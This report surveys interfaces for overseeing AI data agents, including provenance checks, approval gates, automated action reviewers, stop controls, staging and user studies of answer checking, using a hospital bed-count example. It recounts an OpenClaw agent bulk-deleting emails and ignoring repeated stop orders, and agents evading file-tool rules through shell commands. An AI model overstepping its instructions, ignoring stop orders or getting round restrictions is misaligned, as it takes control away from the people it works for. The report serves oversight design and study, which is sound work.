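Provenance is the link from a displayed claim to the data and operations that produced it. An interface that gets provenance by asking the model for its sources is still relying on the model's own account, even though provenance looks like a safer guide than reasoning. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested such accounts by asking three models which sentences in a document supported an answer, then asking the original question again using only those sentences. On average, the sentences led to the same answer 65% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53%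 for Gemini 2 Flash. In the remaining cases, a user who read only the cited sentences would have read too little of the document or the wrong part.

Their own system, BLIP, makes that second question the test. A set of sentences counts as "verifiable provenance" only if the same model, given the same question and nothing but those sentences, produces an equivalent answer. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. Trying every combination of sentences would take far too long, so BLIP works in two phases:

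1. **Pruning.** It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the question and answer. It then adds blocks, starting with the most relevant, until the model can reproduce the answer from them. If it needs many blocks, a search that repeatedly halves the range is cheaper, and one version of BLIP combines the two methods.
2. **Refinement.** It deletes sentences from what is left, keeping each deletion that doesn't change the answer. When a deletion succeeds, it tries two sentences next, then four. It repeats the process until it can remove nothing more.

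A language model judges whether differently worded answers, such as "2012" and "year 2012", are equivalent. On questions about scientific papers averaging about 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the version Lin and colleagues recommend kept 3.3% of the text. It took about eight seconds and cost about 1.3 times as much as answering the question.

The test shows that the model can reproduce the answer from the passage alone, but not that the passage supports the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks when a paper was published, and the model can reproduce the right year from a reference to a different paper. BLIP can return several alternative passages so that a person can look for a better one. It also works poorly for some calculations. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the number 3 alone would pass as minimal provenance for the average.

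BLIP has two limits when applied to the bed count. Removing any row from the register changes the total, so the smallest supporting text is all 72 rows, which saves the user little reading. BLIP also searches only the text that the model received, so it cannot find the closures table, which the bed agent never fetched. For questions that need logical operations on tables, Lin and colleagues recommend having the model write a database query and using established database methods to trace the result. Those methods would reliably identify the 72 rows, but they would not find the missing table either.

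In the paper's user study, eight participants judged answers about four documents: police records, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial report. For each document, they saw some answers with BLIP's passages, some with passages from an ordinary similarity search, and some with no supporting text. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 3.1 for the similarity search passages. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the similarity search. When they had no passages, participants typically tried two keyword searches and skimmed about 18 matches.

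These opinions come from a small group, and the study did not measure how often participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, but the complaints are useful to designers. One complaint was that a passage mentioned a "reporting officer" without making clear whether he had used force himself, which was the point of the question. Participants also found long passages hard to use even when every sentence was necessary, and one asked for highlights showing which sentence supported each part of the answer.

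### Following the code and questioning a step

Data agents often get their answers by running code, so a supporting passage does little to help users check them. WaitGPT, a 2024 research system by Liwenhan Xie and colleagues, was an early attempt to make that code readable as it appeared. According to *MUSE*, WaitGPT draws the generated code as a graph of operations, where the user can inspect the data between operations and change an operation directly. The bed query would become a short chain: load the register, group by ward, count. Someone who can't read SQL could see that no step removes closed beds, if they thought to look for one.

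WaitGPT covers the code for a query or an analysis. MUSE follows a longer run, which may include cleaning data and training a model, and uses a second agent to read the first one's log. The user moves a slider to set the level of detail, from stage titles to raw output. To ask about a step, they drag it into the chat, so they don't have to find the relevant part of the log or describe it. MUSE then retrieves the scripts, files and results connected with that step and answers from them while the first agent keeps working.

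To check a number, the user highlights it and chooses "Help me verify". MUSE proposes several verification plans, and the user picks one. MUSE then inspects the relevant files and, if necessary, writes and runs a script in a separate area so that the pipeline's outputs don't change. In the paper's scenario, a sales manager doubts a model's R² of 0.9296 (a measure of how closely predictions match actual sales). He picks the plan to recompute it and gets the same figure.

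That check confirms only the arithmetic, though he might easily think it confirms more. If the bed manager asked MUSE to recompute the number of beds from the register, the script would return 72 again. To check the register itself, she would need a plan that compares it with another source, such as the closures table or last night's ward report. MUSE's model proposes the plans, and they may not include that comparison, so she may have to think of it herself.

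The study of MUSE assigned 15 people to three interfaces, five to each. One showed raw logs, one showed layered summaries with warnings about suspicious steps, and the third was MUSE, which had the same kind of warnings. Each person worked on two tasks that involved building a prediction model with an agent. The success rate was 90% with MUSE, 90% with the layered summaries, and 50% with raw logs. Tasks took an average of 17 minutes with MUSE, under two minutes longer with the layered summaries, and about 26 minutes with raw logs. With groups this small, the difference in time between MUSE and the layered summaries could easily be chance. Because the raw-log group also had no warnings, the results can't separate the effect of the levels of detail from the effect of the warnings.

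The content of the warnings is more relevant to the bed manager. The largest category, at 56%, was unverified assumptions about the data's structure, where the agent took for granted what a table or column contained. Treating the register as a list of available beds is a mistake of that kind. Participants asked for only two revisions and one explanation in response to warnings about the meaning of the data, but seven revisions in response to warnings about how the agent had tested its model. The paper suggests that people act on a warning when the fix is obvious and leave it when it requires knowledge of the subject. Its participants were working with public datasets on topics such as deliveries and films, and a manager who knows her own wards may be better able to judge such a warning.

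### How an agent updates a live display

In decision support, the agent may also change the chart the user is looking at. With AG-UI, the agent sends the application a stream of events as it works, including the start of a run, pieces of text, tool calls and changes of state. AG-UI defines state as the value that the agent and the application keep in sync. For the ward chart, this could include its filter, its order and where its axis starts.

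There are two ways to send a change of state. AG-UI's *Snapshots and Deltas*, a draft whose wording may still change, explains that a snapshot replaces the whole value and a delta amends part of it. A delta uses JSON Patch, a standard format for listing edits to structured data. (The protocol itself has just reached version 1.0, according to CopilotKit's *Introducing Channels SDK* in October 2026.)

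Suppose the ward chart shows the number of patients expected on each ward, and starts in this state:

```json
{ "filter": "all wards", "sort": "name", "axisMin": 0 }
```

The agent sends a delta with two edits:

```json
[
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/sort", "value": "shortage" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/axisMin", "value": 18 }
]
```

The application applies them in order and redraws the chart from the new state:

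```json
{ "filter": "all wards", "sort": "shortage", "axisMin": 18 }
```

If either edit fails, the application must reject both. A correctly written edit can still fail, for example because a developer has renamed `axisMin` since the agent's instructions were written. The chart then stays in its old order while the agent reports that the wards with shortages are at the top. AG-UI requires the application to give a warning that identifies the failure, but lets it continue with the old state. A warning in a developer's log, which the manager wouldn't see, would arguably satisfy that rule. If the agent learns that its state may differ from the application's, or can't rule that out, it should send a new snapshot, which the application must adopt.

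The user can also change the state. In an example from assistant-ui's *AG-UI Protocol*, a panel redraws whenever a snapshot or delta arrives, and a button lets the user alter the state directly. The screen shows the user's change at once, but the agent receives it only with the next run. Until then, the chart may not match the description in the agent's last message.

AG-UI carries these updates, while other specifications describe what the application should draw. CopilotKit lists Google's A2UI as a format in which the agent describes interface components for the application to render. Google's development kit for A2UI checks the model's output and tries to repair it immediately, so a faithful record would include both the original output and the repaired version that the user saw. MCP-UI instead displays a web page in a frame inside the application. It extends the Model Context Protocol,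 which connects agents to tools, and the later MCP Apps extension also uses frames. The choice affects oversight because an application can record the movement of a slider it draws itself, but it may be able to record activity in a framed page only if the page reports it.

Under AG-UI, applications should also validate any state they receive before displaying it. Validation can reject a chart axis whose starting value is text instead of a number, but it can't detect that an axis starting at 18 is misleading.

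### Changes the user doesn't notice

On the original axis, the orthopaedics bar (20 patients) is about 65% as tall as the general medicine bar (31 patients). When the axis starts at 18, it is only 15% as tall. Every number on the chart is still correct, but orthopaedics now looks nearly empty even though it will be 3 beds short.

When an agent changes a chart's axis and the whole chart redraws at once, people are poor at spotting the change, an effect psychologists call change blindness. All the bars move together, so nothing draws attention to the small number at the bottom of the axis. A filter can be even harder to notice, because the rows it removes leave no gap. The user would have to remember the earlier version, which she may never have seen if she was reading the agent's message when the chart changed.

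People can miss what a filter hides even when they set it themselves. In a case study by Zhao and colleagues, an analyst looking for emergencies in social-media messages selected an area on a map, found few messages, and tried one area after another. Many of the messages had no location attached, so selecting any area hid them. The agent suggested clearing the selection, and reports of a building fire appeared. This was a single session and the analyst belonged to the research team, but she had years of experience. A manager whose agent chose the filter would have even less reason to suspect that it was hiding messages.

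A change highlight marks what the agent altered, for instance with an outline around a chart axis and the label "now starts at 18, previously 0". Deltas make this fairly easy because each one identifies the part of the state that changed. But a "replace" edit contains only the new value, so the application has to keep a copy of the previous state to show the old one. After a snapshot, the application has to compare the old and new states in full to find what changed.

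The highlight should also last as long as the change matters. In Zhao and colleagues' system, tips on using the dashboard disappear after five seconds if ignored. That is sensible for a tip, but a notice about a filter should stay while the filter is active, because someone returning from a phone call may not realise that the chart shows only part of the data. If the agent changes ten things at once and the interface highlights them all equally, users may miss the one that removes rows, so a designer could make changes to filters and axes more prominent than changes to colours or order.

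A version history lets users review changes they missed. The application saves the state after each change, together with the time and the event that caused it. The manager could then open the chart as it was before the agent's first edit, compare it with the current one, and see which tool call changed it. The history has to keep the data as well as the settings. If it saved only "sort by shortage, axis from 18" and fetched the bed counts again, Thursday's chart would show Friday's numbers, and she could no longer see what she had based her decision on.

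## How interfaces let people correct, stop and reverse an agent

A version history shows the bed manager what changed on her screen, but she needs other controls to act on those changes. The table lists the main controls in the order she might use them.

| Control | How the bed manager might use it | What the software must do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a clarifying question | Says that "Saturday" means 8 a.m. | Hold the run until she replies, or show the default it used |
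| Edit the plan | Changes "count the beds" to "count the open beds" | Make the agent follow the edited plan |
| Change a parameter or assumption | Switches from "all beds" to "open beds" | Store the assumption as a value that later steps read |
| Rerun from a chosen step | Restarts at the bed count | Restore the data and conversation from before that step, without repeating actions already taken |
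| Approve or refuse an action | Approves four transfer requests | Hold the tool call until she decides, then run exactly what she approved |
| Pause | Takes a phone call | Finish or cancel the current tool call, start no others and save the state |
| Take over | Corrects a filter herself | Keep the agent from acting meanwhile, and update it on her changes |
| Undo | Goes back to the earlier chart | Keep the earlier state, or have an action that reverses the effect |

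Clarifying questions and lists of assumptions cover only the choices that the agent recognises, so the bed agent might ask the user which hour she means but not what counts as a bed. An editable plan gives her a chance to raise that point herself. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that most of the controls are useful only once she has noticed a problem.

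### Magentic-UI: the controls in one system

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that combines most of these controls. Its agents browse the web, write and run code, and work with files. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns steps to the other agents and sometimes to the user.

If the Orchestrator finds a request unclear, it asks a question. It then drafts a plan in ordinary language, giving each step a title, details and a responsible agent. The user can edit the steps on the screen or ask for changes in the chat, and the agents start on the plan only when the user accepts it. A plan written as a computer program could be more flexible, but it would be harder for users to understand. Editing helps when the user knows something the agent doesn't. In the paper's example, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger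 on Amazon, and the user changes the plan because they know that only Microsoft's site officially sells it.

While the agents work, their browser appears beside the chat. The user can pause the run or take control immediately by clicking in the browser. She is expected to tell the agent about any changes she makes. This safeguard is weak because the agent may misread the page when it resumes if she clears a filter and forgets to mention it. A dashboard with its own filter controls could report the change to the agent automatically.

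The Orchestrator can also interrupt the user for help, but its instructions are to try the other agents first. The developers based this rule on their informal use of the system because they had no data showing when an interruption is worthwhile.

Before each action, an "action guard" checks how the developer labeled that type of action. Actions labeled as never irreversible, such as scrolling, run without a prompt. Those labeled as always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed.

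The user can run several tasks in parallel, and a marker shows which ones need her attention. When a task finishes, she can check the answer by opening the actions and screenshots for each step or by asking follow-up questions. If a follow-up question requires new actions, the system drafts a new plan that takes the earlier task into account.

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a user's help improves agents' results by having language models play the user. The 162 tasks came from GAIA, a set of test questions that can require web browsing, reading files and running code. The simulated user could comment on the plan, help when asked, and supply an answer if the agents gave none. The agents completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% with a simulated user based on a more capable model, and 51.9% with one based on the same model as the agents but given a human-written plan for each task. With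 that last user, the agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

It is unclear how much of that gain came from better oversight. In the 51.9% condition, the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. The human-written plans also often contained the answer, and the simulated user sometimes gave it away despite precautions. The paper calls its results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real users can step in at any time, but this assumes that real users are as well informed and as available as the simulated one. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an agent can make good use of occasional help from someone who knows the task.

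Some of the 12 people in the paper's study found errors in steps that had finished while they weren't watching. Four asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there.

### Correcting a result that others depend on

Suppose the bed manager discovers the five closed beds after the agent has finished and tells it to leave them out. The forecast of 76 patients still stands, but everything the agent calculated from the bed count is now wrong. The last column shows what she would see if the agent corrected only its answer in the chat.

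| Item | Before the correction | Everything recomputed | Only the chat answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the chat | 4 beds short | 9 beds short | 9 beds short |
| Bed count | 72 | 67 | 72 |
| Ranking by shortage | General medicine, surgery | General medicine, orthopaedics, surgery | General medicine, surgery |
| Orthopaedics on the chart | Full but coping | 3 beds short | Full but coping |
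| Draft transfer requests | 4 | 9 | 4 |

The last column is dangerous because the chat confirms that the agent understood her. If she then presses "send", four requests go out.

To prevent this, the software has to record which earlier results each result depends on. The bed count depends on the bed register, and the shortage on each ward depends on the bed count. The answer, ranking, chart and draft requests all depend on the shortages. When the manager changes the count, the software marks every result that depends on it as out of date and recomputes them in order, as a spreadsheet does when someone edits a cell. It doesn't recompute the patient forecast, which doesn't depend on the register. If recomputing takes several minutes, the old chart can stay on the screen with an "out of date" label, but the software should disable the "send" button until the new requests are ready.

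The calculation also has to use the assumption. If the query reads a stored setting such as `beds = "all"`, changing it to `"open"` changes the count. Editing the sentence "all beds on the register are usable" doesn't affect the count if the model only wrote it beside its answer.

Agents make this harder than it is in a spreadsheet because they choose their next step based on earlier results. A neighbouring hospital that can take four patients may not be able to take nine, and an agent given the true shortage might have suggested postponing operations instead. Repeating only the saved steps with the new count will produce nine transfer requests. Restarting the agent from the bed count lets it revise the plan, but it may also change things the manager was happy with. An interface could offer both options and show her how the results differ.

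A rerun can repeat actions that the agent has already taken. If the four requests have gone out and the rerun sends all nine, the other hospital will receive 13 requests for nine patients. The software needs a log of completed actions so that it can send only the five missing requests, two for general medicine and three for orthopaedics.

A correction can also fail to carry over to the next run. Magentic-UI can use the record of a finished task and the user's messages to create a saved plan for similar tasks. If the manager had corrected the count in a table without changing the plan or telling the agent, the saved plan could still contain the step "count the beds", and next Saturday's answer would include closed beds again.

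### Approving exactly what will run

When the manager approves a request for four transfers, the software should send only that request. The agent might revise the request after she clicks, or another program might change a file it uses. To tie her approval to that request, the software saves the tool's name and exact inputs when she approves them, compares them with the call it is about to run, and refuses to run it if they differ. If she edits the request, the software saves the edited version instead.

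OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. According to its *Exec approvals* documentation, approval of a command covers its exact arguments and the folder it runs in. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to that file, and refuses to run it if the file has changed since the approval. The documentation describes this file check as best-effort.

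The approval text a user sees has to match the command the agent will run. The release notes for OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 list a security fix for cases in which the approval text could leave out part of a command (OpenClaw, 2026). In those cases, a user who approved the visible part could have let the hidden part run as well.

Even a display that shows an action exactly can give the user very little information about it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents, mostly coding agents, misusing access to files. In 31 of them, uninformative prompts contributed to the misuse. For example, a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` shows the whole command but not what the script will do. The hospital equivalent would be a prompt to approve "submit transfer plan 318". To decide, the manager needs to see who will receive the requests,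 which patients they concern, and the bed count they are based on.

### Standing rules and automated reviewers

Standing rules let users make some of these decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a system in which users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of consequence, such as spending money, deleting something or sending information. Software between the agent and its tools enforces the rules, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

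When the software first encounters a tool, a language model labels the tool's possible consequences from its name, description and list of inputs. Each time the agent calls the tool, the software looks up the rules for those labels and applies the strictest. If the manager set "ask" for private information and "never" for sending, a tool that emails patient lists could not run. If no rule applies or the model's confidence in a label is low, the software prompts the user.

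The labels describe what a tool can do in general, not what a particular call will do. A messaging tool gets the same label whether the agent is writing to a ward downstairs or to another hospital, so a rule strict enough for messages to other hospitals will also interrupt internal ones. The labels can also be wrong. On 100 tools, including some deliberately difficult cases, the model's set of action labels exactly matched the human annotators' 69% of the time, and its main label matched 90% of the time. If the model assigns a wrong label with high confidence, the software may apply the wrong rule without asking anyone.

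An automated reviewer can judge an agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that combines such a reviewer with standing rules. Tools that only read or search files run without review, as do actions that the user's own rules allow. Edits to files in the project folder also run without review, because the user can examine them afterwards through version control. Most other actions go to the reviewer, a separate model that first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks it again with longer reasoning, which removes many false alarms.

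The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and leaves out the output because it may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found an identifier in a database or made it up.

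For the bed agent, a reviewer like this would check whether the agent had authority to act, but not whether its information was accurate. The reviewer would see that the manager asked which wards would run short and never asked for transfers, which is a good reason to block the four requests. Without access to the register, it could not detect the closed beds.

When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user, or ends the process if the agent is running without an interface. A bed agent blocked from sending requests could follow the instruction by saving them as drafts, but sending them with a different tool would be getting around the restriction.

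Agents do find ways around rules that cover only some of their tools. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, policies covered an agent's built-in file tools but not the commands it could run. An agent blocked from reading a file with the built-in tool could still print its contents with a command such as `cat`. A hospital's rule should therefore cover every message that leaves the building, whichever tool sends it.

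### Four meanings of "stop"

If the manager sees the transfer requests going out and wants them to stop, she could mean several things.

| Kind of stop | What it does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the chat | Gives the model another message to respond to | The current tool call, and later ones if the model doesn't comply |
| A halted process | Ends the run, so that the agent starts no more tool calls | Background jobs the agent started, and requests that other systems have accepted |
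| A revoked permission | Makes the messaging system refuse the agent's requests | The agent's other work, and requests it has already sent |
| A cancelled external action | Withdraws a request from the other hospital | The agent, which may send another |

An incident that happened to Summer Yue in February 2026 shows how much the difference matters. Krebs on Security (2026) identifies her as director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident on his blog, with a description of her screenshot.

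Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. By her account, compaction removed her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which carried a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later message telling the agent that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes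 on the host". The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but a later compaction could remove that promise, just as an earlier one had removed her instruction.

Losing the instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why three orders to stop had no effect. A plausible reason is that OpenClaw passed them to the model as ordinary messages. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 don't mention the incident, but they list new phrases that abort a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The current list of abort phrases, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes all three of Yue's orders.

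The stop phrases work only if they are the whole message, so OpenClaw would treat "Stop deleting my emails" as an ordinary message. By default, the model receives such a message only after its current tool calls finish, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, which may be too late if one of those calls is working through an entire inbox. Users can choose a setting in which any new message aborts the run. Even then, some background processes may continue. The documentation tells users to end those by asking the agent to run another command, but users have little reason to expect this to work if the agent is already ignoring them.

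Yan concludes from the incident that software does not necessarily enforce an instruction given in ordinary language. Other cases support this. Among the 290 reports of file misuse, Zhong and colleagues found 38 in which the model ignored an instruction and 28 in which compaction had removed one. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still could not follow one that compaction had removed. If Yue's software had stored "ask before deleting" as a standing rule outside the conversation, compaction could not have removed it.

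Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If the manager presses "stop" after two of the four requests have gone out, the word "stopped" on the screen could lead her to think that none did, so the interface should list the two that were sent. It is sometimes safer to finish a step than to interrupt it. If the agent has released a patient's bed but not yet booked the new one, stopping immediately leaves the patient with no bed. A stop control should complete or reverse such a pair of actions before it reports that the agent has stopped.

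### Staging and undo

After a user stops an agent, undoing an action requires either a saved copy of the earlier state or a second action that reverses the first. Staging reduces this work by keeping the agent's changes separate from the real data until the user accepts them.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for agents. When an agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original as it was. The agent sees the files as if the change had taken effect, so it can continue working. At the end, the user reviews a list of all the changes. Only the user, not the agent, can then commit the changes to the real files or abort the session, which discards them.

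YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can return to an earlier point without losing the whole session. The researchers tested this on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent detected the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent treated the changes as consistent with its goal, and only the user's review could have caught them. The mistake with the closed beds would also need the user's review, since the agent detected nothing wrong with its count.

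A hospital system could stage the revised ward plan and the draft requests as a single proposal, so that the manager reviews the bed count and the requests together instead of answering four prompts. But a staged proposal can go out of date, for example if two more patients arrive while it is pending. The software should compare the current figures with those the agent used and, if they differ, warn the manager before she commits the proposal.

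Staging works only for changes that the hospital's own software controls. The software can hold a message in an outbox, but an agent whose next step depends on the other hospital's reply has to wait until the message is sent and answered. A short delay before sending also helps, because if requests stay in the outbox for ten minutes after approval, the manager can still cancel them when a nurse calls about the closed bay.

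Some effects cannot be undone. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent reading a secret, and YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in their study for which they could judge recovery, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so these figures don't show how often agents' mistakes in general are permanent.

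The other hospital can release a bed it has reserved for a transfer, but the bed manager may be unable to undo the disclosure of a patient's name and diagnosis once staff there have read them. The agent could first ask only for the number and type of beds, then send the patients' details after the other hospital has agreed and the manager has approved the disclosure.

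## Experiments on checking a finished answer

The bed manager has to notice that something is wrong before she can correct, stop or reverse it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran the experiments closest to her situation, three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype whose agents browse the web and list their steps beside the answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

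Looking up ticket prices is easier than forecasting beds, but users check the results in a similar way. They get an answer and a long record of steps, and have to decide whether to believe the answer.

### What people missed in an ordinary trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, like people who leave an agent working and come back to it. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers in a file, and to work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, participant and agent together failed 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

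These failure rates are for the person and agent together, so they don't isolate the person's share of the failures. The aquarium task shows more about that share. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

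That assumption seems to have depended on the layout of the web page. The agent consistently assumed that the user was a Washington resident when using the site of a children's museum, which lists all its prices together, but consistently assumed that the user was not a resident on the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box. The hospital's count included closed beds for a similar reason, since leaving them out would have taken an extra step.

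Participants also let visible problems pass. One read in the log that the basket held three items and believed it, though the browser had added only two. Another said the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official site but decided to trust it anyway. Nine of the 12 complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to follow, and several checked the details only if something in the result seemed unlikely.

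What counted as a right answer wasn't always clear. One participant received five of six recipes and called that "probably good enough". The three who noticed that aquarium prices vary by day each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or the weekend price.

### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter summaries, each with the full trace available beside it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary briefly described the result and the process, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

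Participants judged finished answers to questions such as which gyms are within five miles of a certain museum. They could say that an answer was right, that it was wrong, or that they had too little information to tell. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | 95% interval | Correct answers misjudged | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
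| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 22–59% | 1 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 33–71% | 2 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 45–81% | 0 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The intervals come from applying a standard formula for proportions to the counts. They overlap a good deal. They are also probably too narrow, because the formula treats each judgement as independent, but most participants made two per design.

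Other features of the study also weaken the comparison. Each summary came with its own three questions, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to spot. The marking also differed, because the reply "insufficient information" counted as correct for both wrong answers in the citation set but for only one of the two in each of the other sets. The results are a good reason to test the specification further, which is how the researchers used them, but they don't establish that people catch 26 percentage points more errors with it than with a flowchart.

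Participants' preferences are a poor substitute for such a test. On average they ranked the specification first and the full trace last. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

The main reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable. Six of the 12 said something like this. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was right.

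A reasonable process is only weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can write a good plan and then carry it out badly. For illustration, suppose that 10% of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 90% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then lowers the chance that the answer is wrong from 10% to about 9%. The bed manager would have planned the count the same way as the agent, so reading its plan could easily reassure her.

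A flowchart draws attention to the sequence of steps rather than how the agent carried out each one, but it can still reveal a missing step. One question was about hikes recommended by people with children, and a participant caught the error by noticing that no step checked whether the reviewers had children. The error with the closed beds was also a missing step.

Visible evidence could be falsely reassuring too. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others didn't open all the screenshots when several supported the same point.

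Hiding the process caused different problems. Some participants found the specification disjointed, and they returned to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. One explained that an early error makes everything after it suspect, which is hard to see if a summary presents the steps out of order.

### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

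The third study tested a new interface against a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace, with 12 people who hadn't taken part before. The new interface listed the requirements and assumptions below the trace and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant something contradicted the requirement.

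Each participant judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. The researchers swapped the sets of questions between the interfaces, which avoids the main weakness of the second study. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely. They answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
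|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 | |
| Time taken when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

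Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages and averages. By these counts, the catch rate was 54% with both interfaces. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the ordinary trace.

Participants recognised errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, though the interval includes zero. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.0) than when it was wrong (3.6), so low confidence was a rough guide to which answers to recheck. Worryingly, that difference disappeared with the new interface (4.7 when right, 4.8 when wrong), so confidence no longer helped. This result rests on 11 missed errors with each interface. Its interval only just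 excludes zero, and some participants gave more than one of the answers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. They wrote the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. Software that generated the annotations would add its own mistakes, but it might also catch some of the agent's if it checked independently. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

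People also checked what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 participants verified things like arithmetic, and those who did often missed an error elsewhere. Similarly, confirming that 76 − 72 = 4 would not help a manager find the closed beds. A very short list of assumptions would itself be a clue that something was missing, and two participants did suspect this when they saw one.

### Showing what an answer left out

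The specification could list only what the agent had considered. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that also shows what an answer about research papers left out. A language model breaks both the papers and the answer into claims and matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim in a paper, with its evidence. Relevant claims that the answer didn't use appear on red cards, and a bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

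Like BLIP, which traces answers to source passages, PaperTrail works only with the documents it is given. Its matching also depends on a model extracting the claims first. In two tests against existing collections of claims, this step recovered 62% and 88% of them.

In the experiment, 26 NASA researchers edited two 300-word drafts that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary display that linked sentences to source passages. They could question the model as they worked. Their trust in the model averaged 3.7 out of 7 after using PaperTrail and 4.2 after using the ordinary display, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015). They also rated PaperTrail less usable.

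Participants edited the draft about as much with PaperTrail as without it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft's wording survived, with 1 meaning that a participant had changed nothing of substance. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

They describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour, but the measure can't show whether people caught more or fewer errors, because rewriting a good sentence lowers the score more than correcting one false number. Lower trust is also ambiguous, since participants may have become better at spotting unsupported claims or just more suspicious of everything.

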